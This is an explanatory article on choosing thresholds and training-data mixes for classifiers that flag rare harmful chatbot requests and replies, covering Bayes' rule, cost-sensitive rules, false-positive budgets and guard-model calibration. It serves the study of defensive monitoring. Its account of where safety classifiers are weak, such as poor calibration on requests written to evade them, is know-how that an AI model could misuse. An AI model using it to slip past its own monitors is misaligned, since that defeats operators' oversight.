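# Decision Thresholds and Resampling in Classifiers for Rare Harmful AI Requests and Outputs

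## What the classifiers do and why rarity matters

Large AI companies run classifiers alongside their chatbots. A classifier is a program that gives a piece of text a numerical score, and a higher score means the text is more likely to be harmful. "Harmful" means whatever the operator's written policy forbids, such as sexual material involving children or help with biological weapons. The operator picks a threshold, and the system acts when a score passes it, perhaps by blocking the reply or sending the case to a reviewer. OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, alongside human review.

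Almost all traffic is harmless, which makes the classifiers hard to judge. A classifier that correctly passes 99.9% of harmless cases can still be wrong about 99 of every 100 cases it flags. An operator unhappy with that result can move the threshold or retrain the classifier on a different mix of harmful and harmless examples. These two remedies are easy to confuse but have different effects.

### What the classifier scores

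A classifier can score the user's request, the model's reply, or both together. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) treated classifying requests and classifying replies as separate tasks in *Llama Guard*, a safeguard model from Meta, because users mostly ask for information and AI systems mostly supply it.

Scoring requests and replies separately can miss harm that is visible only when the two are read together. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a research summary from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a reply about "food flavorings". The reply looks innocent on its own, but the request shows that the phrase is code for chemical reagents. Anthropic's researchers therefore built a classifier that scores the exchange, meaning the request together with the reply. In tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026),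 human testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against separate request and reply classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That is less than half the rate, though 2 is a small count and the two systems guarded different Claude models (a difference the researchers think mattered little). The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

The classifier scores the request first and then keeps scoring as the reply grows, so the system can stop a reply partway through. A single exchange can still be too little to judge by. OpenAI notes that some signs of risk are spread over many messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations.

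### Where the score comes from

The score often comes from a language model that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further on labelled examples. Llama Guard began as Llama 2 7B, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. Inan and colleagues trained it to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and then list the categories of harm involved. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token of the answer can serve as the score. Some other moderation tools produce a score for each category of harm, and Inan and colleagues used the highest of these as the overall score.

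A cheaper method reuses computation that the chatbot has already done. As a language model produces text, it computes a long list of numbers at every token, its internal activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score}_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

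Here $\psi_t$ is the activations at token $t$, $w$ is the weights and $b$ is a constant. The sum before squeezing, $z$, is the logit. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average the logit over 16 tokens so that a single odd token cannot get a whole exchange flagged. They estimate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Their own probe, which ran on a Claude model, performed almost as well as a fine-tuned classifier on about 7,000 stored attempts to trick a chatbot past its safeguards, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

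A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm only if the classifier is well calibrated, that is, if its scores match observed frequencies. For example, about a fifth of all exchanges with a score near 0.2 should turn out to be harmful. *ProbGuard* (2026) aims for calibration by replacing the usual safe-or-unsafe label with the probability that the rest of a reply will be unsafe, which it estimates by sampling possible continuations. A threshold can work without calibration, but only if harmful exchanges usually score higher than harmless ones. The scores can be on any scale.

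### What happens after a flag

The mildest response to a flag is to log the exchange. A system can also escalate the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier that makes the final decision. A wrong flag then uses some computing time, but the user notices nothing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes sending flagged requests to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one. Other systems refuse the request outright.

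Penalties against accounts are harsher. Anthropic may warn, suspend or ban users who break its policies. In the first half of 2026, it counted 398,000 appeals against bans and overturned 42,000 bans on appeal. These figures include bans unrelated to a classifier's score, so they don't measure classifier error, but they show that wrong decisions affect many customers.

Whether a flag is wrong depends on the policy. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions as a safety margin, including many that were very likely innocent. Flagging a student's question about viruses could be correct under a rule that covers all of virology and wrong under one that covers only weapons. The rates below are well defined only once the operator has decided which exchanges count as harmful.

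### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Take an invented service that handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier flags 90% of the harmful exchanges and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Every exchange then falls into one of four cells:

| | Harmful (100) | Harmless (9,999,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives | about 10,000 false positives |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives | about 9,989,900 true negatives |

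Most of the vocabulary of the field consists of ratios between these cells.

- The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are harmful, here 100 in 10 million, or 1 in 100,000.
- The detection rate is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags, here 90%. Other names for it are recall and true positive rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier flags, here 0.1%.
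- The flag rate is the share of all exchanges that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. Here it is about 0.101%.
- Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful: 90 out of about 10,090, or 0.9%.

People most often confuse the false positive rate with precision. The false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that is flagged, while precision is the share of flags that are correct. In this example, about 99% of flags are wrong even though the false positive rate is 0.1%.

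When harm is this rare, nearly every flag is a false positive, so the flag rate and the false positive rate are almost equal. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic over a month, and Anthropic's summary gives the same 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless here. The classifier in the table makes about 10,010 mistakes a day and is 99.9% accurate, while a program that never flags anything makes 100 mistakes and is 99.999% accurate. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for data with one rare class, describes the same problem in mammography data, where a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy and a rule that always predicted the common class reached 97.68%.

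### Precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an exchange is harmful once the classifier has flagged it:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{P(\text{harmful})\,P(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{flag})}$$

The left-hand side is precision. Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false positive rate. Flags come from two groups: harmful exchanges contribute $\pi d$ of all traffic and harmless ones contribute $(1-\pi)f$. The flag rate is the sum of the two, so

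$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

If the same classifier is tested on exchanges of which half are harmful, $d$ and $f$ stay the same but $\pi$ is 0.5, so precision is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.001), or 99.9%. In service, nearly all of its flags are wrong. Test data with this kind of mix are easy to find. For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues labelled 13,997 requests, of which 48% were harmful, as were 53% of the matching replies. They set aside a random quarter of this material for evaluation.

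Dividing the probability of harm by the probability of no harm gives a version of the formula that is easier to use in one's head:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{d}{f}$$

The last factor is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is among harmful exchanges than among harmless ones. The observation can be a flag, a particular score or the content of the exchange itself. In the running example, the ratio for a flag is 0.9 / 0.001, or 900. That is strong evidence by most standards, but the odds of harm start at 1 to 99,999, so multiplying them by 900 raises them only to roughly 1 to 111.

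Suppose the operator raises the threshold until the detection rate falls to 70% and the false positive rate to 0.01%. The system now catches 70 harmful exchanges a day and raises about 1,000 false flags. Precision rises sevenfold to about 6.5%, but the system misses 20 more harmful exchanges a day. At the original 90% detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or 90 false flags in 10 million exchanges, for half of all flags to be correct.

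Improving detection raises precision much less. If the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges and its false positive rate stayed at 0.1%, precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1%.

### Axelsson's argument

Computer security researchers faced this problem well before chatbots existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. He started with a medical example in which a test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people that the false positives far outnumber the true ones. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how common a condition is when estimating the chance that someone has it.

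Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000. With perfect detection and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66%. If the detection rate falls to 70%, precision is still 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2% even with perfect detection. He concluded that false alarms limit such a system far more than missed attacks do.

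Axelsson also judged, from studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, that most would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. He conceded that nobody had tested this in computer security, and his traffic figures were also assumptions. His arithmetic does not depend on the claim about operators.

How far his pessimism applies here depends on what a flag triggers. If reviewers must read every flagged exchange, those at the invented service would read about 10,000 a day to find 90. If a flag only triggers a second automatic check, 10,000 flags in 10 million exchanges may be acceptable. Low precision is therefore not a fault in itself, and how much of it an operator should accept depends on its consequences.

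Axelsson also calculated the chance that an exchange without a flag is harmless. It is close to 100% at any plausible setting, but this is little reassurance because harmful exchanges are so rare. In the running example, 99.999% of unflagged exchanges would be harmless even if the classifier caught nothing.

### How rare harmful exchanges are

Companies publish few figures on how rare harmful requests and outputs are. The clearest come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which concerns users in distress, not users with bad intentions. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week, a figure Gizmodo attributes to OpenAI, those shares come to about 9 million and 1.8 million messages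 a week.

OpenAI's figures are higher when counted by user. It estimates that 0.15% of the people active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially as its methods improve, because small differences in measurement have large effects on numbers this small.

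A classifier would have much higher precision at rates like these than at 1 in 100,000. With 90% detection and a 0.1% false positive rate, precision would be about 31% at a base rate of 0.05% and about 8% at 0.01%.

The numbers look much smaller for biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, its biology classifiers had not run on about 133 million exchanges from the contractors who give feedback on its models. Anthropic reviewed the exchanges with one of its own models, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

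The 1,197 flags amount to about 1 in 111,000 of the 133 million exchanges, and the 62 unexplained flags to about 1 in 2 million. These ratios are rough, because a transcript can hold several exchanges and any cases the search missed are not counted. Contractors are also not customers, so the rate among the public could be quite different. A base rate of 1 in 100,000 is at least not an absurdly low assumption for the gravest kinds of harm.

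### Moving the threshold or changing the training data

Rarity causes problems in training as well as in use. As Intharah and colleagues explain, a learner that minimises its overall error can ignore the rare class and still do well. To counter this, developers can resample the training set to change its class mix, by dropping harmless examples, repeating harmful ones or synthesising new ones. They can also reweight, which keeps the same examples but makes errors on the rare class count for more in the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Both methods produce a new classifier with new scores, whereas moving the threshold happens after training and doesn't change the scores.

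Retraining can help. Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier, generated new training data from them and retrained it. In its tests, the retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. But the update also changed which requests the classifier was supposed to let through, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of the class mix alone.

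Changing the training set doesn't change the base rate in live traffic. In the precision formula, $\pi$ stays at 1 in 100,000, so a new class mix can help only through $d$ and $f$. Changing the old classifier's threshold also changes these two rates. Resampling or reweighting is therefore worthwhile if it produces a better pair of rates than the old classifier could at any threshold.

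## Choosing a threshold from costs, error budgets or review capacity

Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false flags but increases misses, so the operator has to decide how many false flags to accept for each extra harmful exchange caught. The operator can assign a weight to each kind of error, cap the false positive rate, or flag as many exchanges as its reviewers have time to read.

### Pricing the two errors

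Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of flagging a harmless exchange and $C_{FN}$ the cost of missing a harmful one, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. Take an exchange that is harmful with probability $p$. Flagging it is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost of a flag is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. The expected cost of letting it through is $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} \le p\,C_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

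Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this threshold for any sensible table of costs, including tables where correct decisions have costs or benefits. The simpler version above follows Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, and depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false flag, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, and the operator should flag even an exchange that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Elkan points out that it can likewise be rational for a bank to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

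The rule can also be written as a likelihood ratio. The inequality above is the same as $p/(1-p) \ge C_{FP}/C_{FN}$, and by Bayes' rule the odds on the left are the odds at the base rate $\pi$ multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the exchange's content, $\Lambda(x)$. So the operator should flag when

$$\Lambda(x) \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

At the invented service, where 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a cost ratio of 1,000 means that flagging an exchange requires a likelihood ratio of at least 99,999 / 1,000, or about 100. If harm were ten times as common, a likelihood ratio of about 10 would be enough.

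The two settings of the invented classifier, which catch 90 and 70 of the 100 harmful exchanges, show how the costs assigned to errors affect the choice of threshold. The table gives costs in units of one false flag.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | No classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flags per day | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Misses per day | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 | 20,000 | 31,000 | 100,000 |
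| Total cost if a miss costs 100 | 11,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

With the smaller weight on misses, the lower threshold is worse than having no classifier. The two thresholds are equally good when one miss is as bad as 450 false flags, because moving from the higher threshold to the lower one adds 9,000 false flags and 20 catches. The choice between them should therefore compare the harm of a miss with the 450 false flags per additional catch. The lower threshold's average of 111 false flags per catch makes it look better than it is.

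Elkan warns that people often get costs wrong by measuring them from different baselines. A well-known German loan dataset came with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for correct decisions. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so the two refusal costs should be equal. The 1 is a lost profit that should have been recorded as a gain from lending to customers who repay. An operator makes the same mistake if it counts a refused user's lost answer as a cost of blocking and also counts the answer as a benefit of not blocking.

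How much an error matters can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank \$20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth \$20. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a \$100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a \$1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. By the same logic, a classifier that covers both insults and nerve agents needs a separate threshold for each.

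The cost rule needs more information than the other two. *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning* (Scott and Nowak, 2005) notes that cost-based methods assume known relative costs and some estimate of how common each class is. The rule also treats the score as a true probability. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that if the model cannot represent the true probabilities, fitting it in the usual way and moving the threshold no longer gives the lowest cost, even with unlimited data.

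Ling and Sheng describe empirical thresholding, which does not need accurate probabilities. The operator tries many thresholds on labelled data and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. The scores must still rank exchanges in roughly the right order, and the labelled data must have the same share of harmful exchanges as live traffic, or the operator must correct for the difference.

### Are guard models calibrated?

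Researchers call Llama Guard and similar classifiers guard models. In the largest published check of whether such models' scores work as probabilities, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 public datasets. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were correct:

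$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of predictions. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own verdict, "safe" or "unsafe".

The results were poor. The lowest average error was 14.4% for judging requests, by the model WildGuard, and 11.4% for judging replies, by MD-Judge. The original Llama Guard averaged 28.5% on requests. Most errors were due to overconfidence, and several models gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. Errors also varied widely around the averages. For example, WildGuard's error was 4.4% on one set of requests and 33.8% on another.

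Calibration was worse on requests written to slip past safeguards. WildGuard had an F1 (a combined measure of precision and detection rate) of 92.8% on these requests, but a calibration error of 34.9%. Its verdicts were usually right, but its confidence was a poor guide to when they were wrong. Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the reply. Llama Guard 2's calibration error was 5.8% on replies from one chatbot and 39.4% on replies from another, so an operator who updates its chatbot may need to recalibrate the guard even if the guard hasn't changed.

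Liu and colleagues then tried repairs that need no retraining, but none worked in every case. Temperature scaling divides the model's logits by a constant, chosen on labelled data, which pulls extreme scores towards the middle. It lowered Llama Guard's average error on replies from 22.7% to 19.4% but barely changed WildGuard's on requests. Contextual calibration measures the model's bias on an empty input and corrects for it. This helped most models a little on requests, but it raised WildGuard's average error from 14.4% to 24.1%.

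Some newer guards are better calibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports a calibration error of 4.3% for ResponseGuard, a small model that handles images as well as text, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average calibration error of the models compared, at 8.75%. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the best classifiers in that comparison, but their confidence is less reliable, so an operator can't infer good calibration from good benchmark results.

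Low calibration error is not enough either. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), on scores for deciding when to trust a model's output, points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by scoring every case at the base rate. At the invented service, such a classifier would score every exchange 0.00001, so an operator using a threshold of 0.001 would never flag anything.

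ECE is also unsuitable for thresholds this low. If a classifier called every exchange at the invented service "safe" with full confidence, it would miss all 100 harmful exchanges in 10 million, yet its calibration error would be only 0.001%. The operator needs to know whether exchanges with a score near 0.001 are harmful about once in a thousand, and none of these studies tests that. Checking it would mean labelling about 10,000 exchanges with scores in that range to find ten harmful ones. The published benchmarks can't be used instead because their share of harmful cases is far higher. An operator should treat a guard model's score as a ranking until it has calibrated the score on its own traffic.

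### Capping the false positive rate

An operator who trusts neither the classifier's probabilities nor the estimates of how bad each kind of error is can set an error budget. It picks the largest false positive rate it will tolerate, $\alpha$, and looks for the highest detection rate within that limit. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, gives the best possible rule for doing this.

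Under the lemma, the operator should flag an exchange when its likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff $c$, chosen so that the false positive rate is exactly $\alpha$. If many exchanges are exactly at the cutoff, the operator flags a random share of them. No other rule with a false positive rate of $\alpha$ or less has a higher detection rate.

To prove the lemma, suppose a different rule uses up the same budget. Compared with the lemma's rule, it must leave out some content with a ratio above $c$ and add some with a ratio below $c$. Because the budgets are equal, the omitted and added content contain the same share $m$ of harmless exchanges. The omitted content contains at least a share $c \times m$ of harmful exchanges, and the added content contains at most that share, so the different rule can't catch more harmful exchanges than the lemma's rule.

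This argument does not use the base rate, because neither the detection rate nor the false positive rate depends on it. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) also notes this property. It is an advantage when nobody knows the base rate to within a factor of ten, as with biological weapons.

In practice the operator has only a score, not the true likelihood ratio. A threshold on the score is still the best rule if the score ranks exchanges in the same order as the ratio. To set the threshold, the operator scores a large sample of harmless exchanges, which are easy to collect, and finds the score that a share $\alpha$ of them exceed. With a budget of 0.01%, 100 exchanges in a sample of a million score above the threshold. A threshold that meets the budget on the sample can still exceed it in deployment. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating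 characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) addresses how to control that risk.

Calibration is irrelevant when a budget sets the threshold. Temperature scaling changes every score but keeps them in the same order, so the same exchanges fall within a budget before and after. A budget does require fine distinctions among the highest scores, which some guards don't make. Na examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. If 5% of harmless exchanges score 1, no threshold can produce a false positive rate of 1%. With a 1% budget, this guard kept only about a tenth of its detection rate.

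*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) similarly warns against choosing a classifier by its accuracy. In one comparison of three ways to run the same 32-billion-parameter model, overall accuracy ranged only from 80.5% to 82.2%. But at a 1% false positive rate, the detection rate ranged from 24% to 36%, and the least accurate version detected the most.

Ignoring the base rate also has a drawback. If harmful traffic at the invented service rose from 100 exchanges a day to 10,000, an operator using the cost rule with a ratio of 1,000 would lower its likelihood ratio cutoff from about 100 to about 1, while an operator with a fixed budget would keep the same cutoff. If harmful traffic disappeared, a budget of 0.01% would still allow 1,000 false flags a day, even though there would be no harmful exchanges to catch.

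### Flagging what reviewers can read

When people must review the flagged exchanges, their capacity may determine the threshold. Under the capacity rule, the operator flags the $k$ highest-scoring exchanges each day, where $k$ is the number that reviewers can handle. The threshold is then the $k$-th highest score, and the flag rate is $k$ divided by the day's traffic.

The invented service produces about 10,090 flags a day at its lower threshold and 1,070 at its higher one. If each flag takes five minutes to read, reviewing them all takes about 105 eight-hour shifts a day at the lower threshold and 11 at the higher one. A company with a dozen reviewers per day can read every flag only at the higher threshold, so its review capacity in effect determines the choice.

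The review-capacity rule needs only a ranking of scores, without probabilities, a base rate or weights for each kind of error. Unlike the other two rules, it also gives reviewers a steady workload. The day's highest scores are unknown until the day is over, so an operator who wants to act sooner has to estimate the threshold from recent traffic and adjust it as the queue fills.

The weakness of reviewing the $k$ highest-scoring exchanges each day is that the workload stays the same whatever is happening. On a quiet day nearly all of those exchanges are harmless, and during a surge some harmful exchanges go unreviewed just because others scored higher. The operator can detect this by checking the lowest-ranked exchanges that reviewers read. If one in 100 of these is harmful, and the operator would pay to review an exchange with a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful, it should hire more reviewers.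 If reviewers never find anything harmful in the bottom half of the queue, the operator could shorten it.

Sometimes the scarce resource is computing time or a stronger model. *SafeLens* (2026), a system for screening video, uses a fast classifier to decide the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a slower one. The threshold for passing a case on depends on how much delay is acceptable in the application. *UniGuard* (2026) tests a similar policy, in which a guard decides high-confidence cases itself and defers the rest to a person or a stronger model. A version trained without a calibration step looked accurate on the cases it decided, but it decided far fewer cases. Such a guard shifts work to the reviewers, so operators should check how many cases it defers as well as its accuracy on the rest.

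### Different actions on the same score

So far every wrong flag has had the same cost, but the cost depends on the action the flag triggers. Wrongly logging an exchange does almost no damage, while wrongly blocking one can lose a customer. The actions also differ in how much harm they prevent. Logging doesn't stop the reply, and a weaker model that answers instead might still give away something useful. Elkan's general formula covers both differences if the operator replaces $C_{FN}$ with the harm the action avoids when the exchange is harmful, and $C_{FP}$ with the cost of taking that action on a harmless exchange.

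The figures below are invented, in units of one wrongly blocked exchange. Each action is compared with doing nothing.

| Action | Cost if the exchange is harmless | Harm avoided if it is harmful | Act when the probability exceeds | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent logging | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| Answer from a weaker model | 0.2 | 800 | 0.00025 | 25 |
| Block | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 100 |
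| Human review | 5 | 500 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

Human review has the highest threshold in this example because a reviewer's time costs more than one refused answer, and the reviewer may not see the reply until after the user has read it. The order would change with different costs. For example, a company with cheap reviewers and demanding customers might review far more than it blocks.

When several actions are available, the operator should also compare them with each other. Blocking is better than doing nothing when the odds that an exchange is harmful exceed 0.001, but using a weaker model avoids 800 of the 1,000 units of harm at a fifth of the cost. Blocking instead of using the weaker model costs another 0.8 units on a harmless exchange and avoids another 200 on a harmful one, so it is worthwhile only when the odds exceed 0.004. Adding a milder option should therefore make the operator block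 less.

Published figures for the cost of a false flag are hard to find. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guards adapted to Taiwan, reports from field experience that false positives can badly harm the user's experience and raise maintenance costs, but it gives no figure for either.

ResponseGuard can check a reply after every sentence and stop it partway through. In Na's tests with a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95% of harmful replies before they finished, usually very early, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Na chose this threshold to intercept harmful replies early, and distinguishes it from the strict setting a service would use to keep false positives low. At the invented service, a 28.5% false positive rate would cut off 2.85 million harmless replies a day. The same threshold might be fine for starting a quick second check that users never see.

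### Catastrophic harms with no agreed price

The cost rule is hardest to apply to the harms that operators worry about most. If a classifier misses an exchange that might help someone build a biological weapon, the cost of the miss depends on the chance that the user is serious, the chance that the reply makes a difference, the chance that the attack succeeds and the number of people it would kill. If each of these four is known only to within a factor of ten, their product could be off by a factor of 10,000.

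If estimates of how many false flags are as bad as one miss range from 10,000 to 100 million, the blocking policies they imply differ greatly. At the low end, the probability threshold is about 0.0001 and the likelihood ratio must exceed 10, as in an ordinary filter. At the high end, the threshold is 0.00000001, far below the base rate of 1 in 100,000. The operator should then block every exchange unless its content is at least 1,000 times more typical of harmless traffic than of harmful traffic. That could rule out most of biology and chemistry, and much else. Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5 looks like a move in that direction. No classifier could support such a threshold, because checking a probability of 1 in 100 million would take hundreds of millions of labelled exchanges.

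An error budget can be set without deciding how much worse one kind of error is than the other. People who disagree strongly about how bad a pandemic would be may still agree that wrongly blocking 0.1% of harmless exchanges is tolerable. The operator can measure that rate, publish it and hold to it. Some people also think it is wrong to trade deaths against refused questions at all, and a budget doesn't require them to say how many refusals equal a death.

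The objection is that an operator who chooses a budget is still judging how bad a miss is relative to a false flag, but without stating that judgement. An operator who sets the budget at 0.01% instead of 0.1% gives up 20 catches a day to avoid 9,000 false flags. That choice treats a miss as less bad than 450 false flags, even if nobody did the calculation. This could be reasonable for spam, but hardly anyone would defend it for biological weapons.

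The objection is correct, but operators can still use budgets if they calculate the price each one implies. In this example, every estimate in the dispute, from 10,000 to 100 million, is above the implied price of 450, so all sides should prefer the looser budget. The disagreement matters only when the implied price falls inside the disputed range. The operator then has to use judgement, because no formula can settle the choice.

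Another option is to cap the miss rate and accept whatever false positive rate follows. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* states the Neyman-Pearson problem in this form, with the limit on the more serious error. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) includes an extreme version, which sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example so that the classifier misses none of them. This is attractive for grave harms, but one oddly worded example with a very low score can lower the threshold so far that the system flags much of its harmless traffic. The classifier may also still miss new harmful examples.

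### The default of 0.5

Many classifiers use a default threshold of 0.5 that nobody chose for the task. Elkan traces it to standard learning methods, which are designed to maximize accuracy and so treat false positives and false negatives as equally bad. The default can be hard to notice in guard models because, as *TWGuard* explains, they normally output "safe" or "unsafe" without a score. Picking the more probable of the two words is the same as using a threshold of 0.5.

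The meaning of a 0.5 threshold depends on the data used to calibrate the score. If the score is a true probability for live traffic, 0.5 is the right threshold only if a miss is exactly as bad as a false flag. At the invented service, the system would then flag only items with a likelihood ratio of at least 99,999, so it would flag almost nothing. If the developers instead calibrated the score on test data that were half harmful, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1. Using that threshold at the invented service is right only if a miss is 99,999 times as bad as a false flag.

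Several proposed replacements have the same problem. Hong, Ghosh and Srinivasan (2016), in *Dealing with Class Imbalance using Thresholding*, call 0.5 arbitrary and set the threshold at the share of positive cases in the data. *Beyond Red-Teaming* also reports a threshold chosen by the Youden index, which maximises the detection rate minus the false positive rate. Ling and Sheng mention that people who don't know the costs sometimes set them in inverse proportion to how common each class is. With well-calibrated scores, all of these methods amount to flagging whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1. That is reasonable when the classes are of similar size, but when only 1 case in 100,000 is positive, it treats one miss as being as bad as 99,999 false flags, probably without the operator knowing.

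*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) plots the results of three models at a range of thresholds. The benchmark has 21,640 samples in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For two fine-tuned guards, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose, so results at the usual threshold of 0.5 understated how well both models could perform.

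F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by the number of flagged exchanges plus the number of harmful ones. Flagging one more exchange with probability $p$ of harm adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if $p$ is more than half the current F1. So if the best F1 is 0.8, the best threshold for a calibrated score is 0.4. An F1 peak at a threshold near 0.1 suggests that these guards score harmful content too low. The paper also reports that LlamaGuard-3 8B judged both parts safe in 25% of the cases where the request and the reply were both harmful, which fits this explanation.

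These results don't show that 0.1 is the right threshold for a live service. Two of the benchmark's three parts have balanced classes, so false positives lower F1 much less there than in real traffic. F1 also doesn't account for how much worse a miss is than a false flag for the operator. At the invented service, the lower threshold has an F1 of about 0.02 and the higher one about 0.12, but the lower threshold is the better choice whenever one miss is worse than 450 false flags.

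The third model, Gemma-3-it 27B, is a general-purpose model that Tasawong and colleagues used zero-shot, without training it for the task. Its results barely changed with the threshold, and it tended to flag too much at every setting. All three models also gave confident scores to content that human annotators had labelled as sensitive, a category between safe and harmful where middling scores would have made sense. With so few scores in the middle, moving the threshold does little, and the operator has to change the classifier itself.

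## How resampling and reweighting change a classifier's scores

To improve a classifier for a rare class, developers often start by changing the mix of examples it learns from. In theory, three of the four common methods raise the predicted odds of harm by exactly the same factor for every exchange, so an operator could get the same decisions from the old classifier by moving its threshold. The fourth method, SMOTE, has a less predictable effect.

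### Four ways to change the mix

Suppose the developers have labels for a full day of traffic at the invented service, containing 100 harmful exchanges and 9,999,900 harmless ones, and want the two classes to count equally in training.

Random undersampling discards harmless examples at random until only 100 remain. Training then takes very little compute, but the classifier learns from 200 examples instead of 10 million. Random oversampling keeps every example and repeats the harmful ones until there are 99,999 copies of each. Class weighting keeps the training set unchanged and multiplies each example's contribution to the training loss by a weight. Hong and colleagues give the weights that balance two classes. If the rare class has a share $\mu$ of the examples, each rare example gets a weight of $1/(2\mu)$ and each common one a weight of $1/(2(1-\mu))$. For the day's traffic, the weights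 are 50,000 for a harmful exchange and just over 0.5 for a harmless one.

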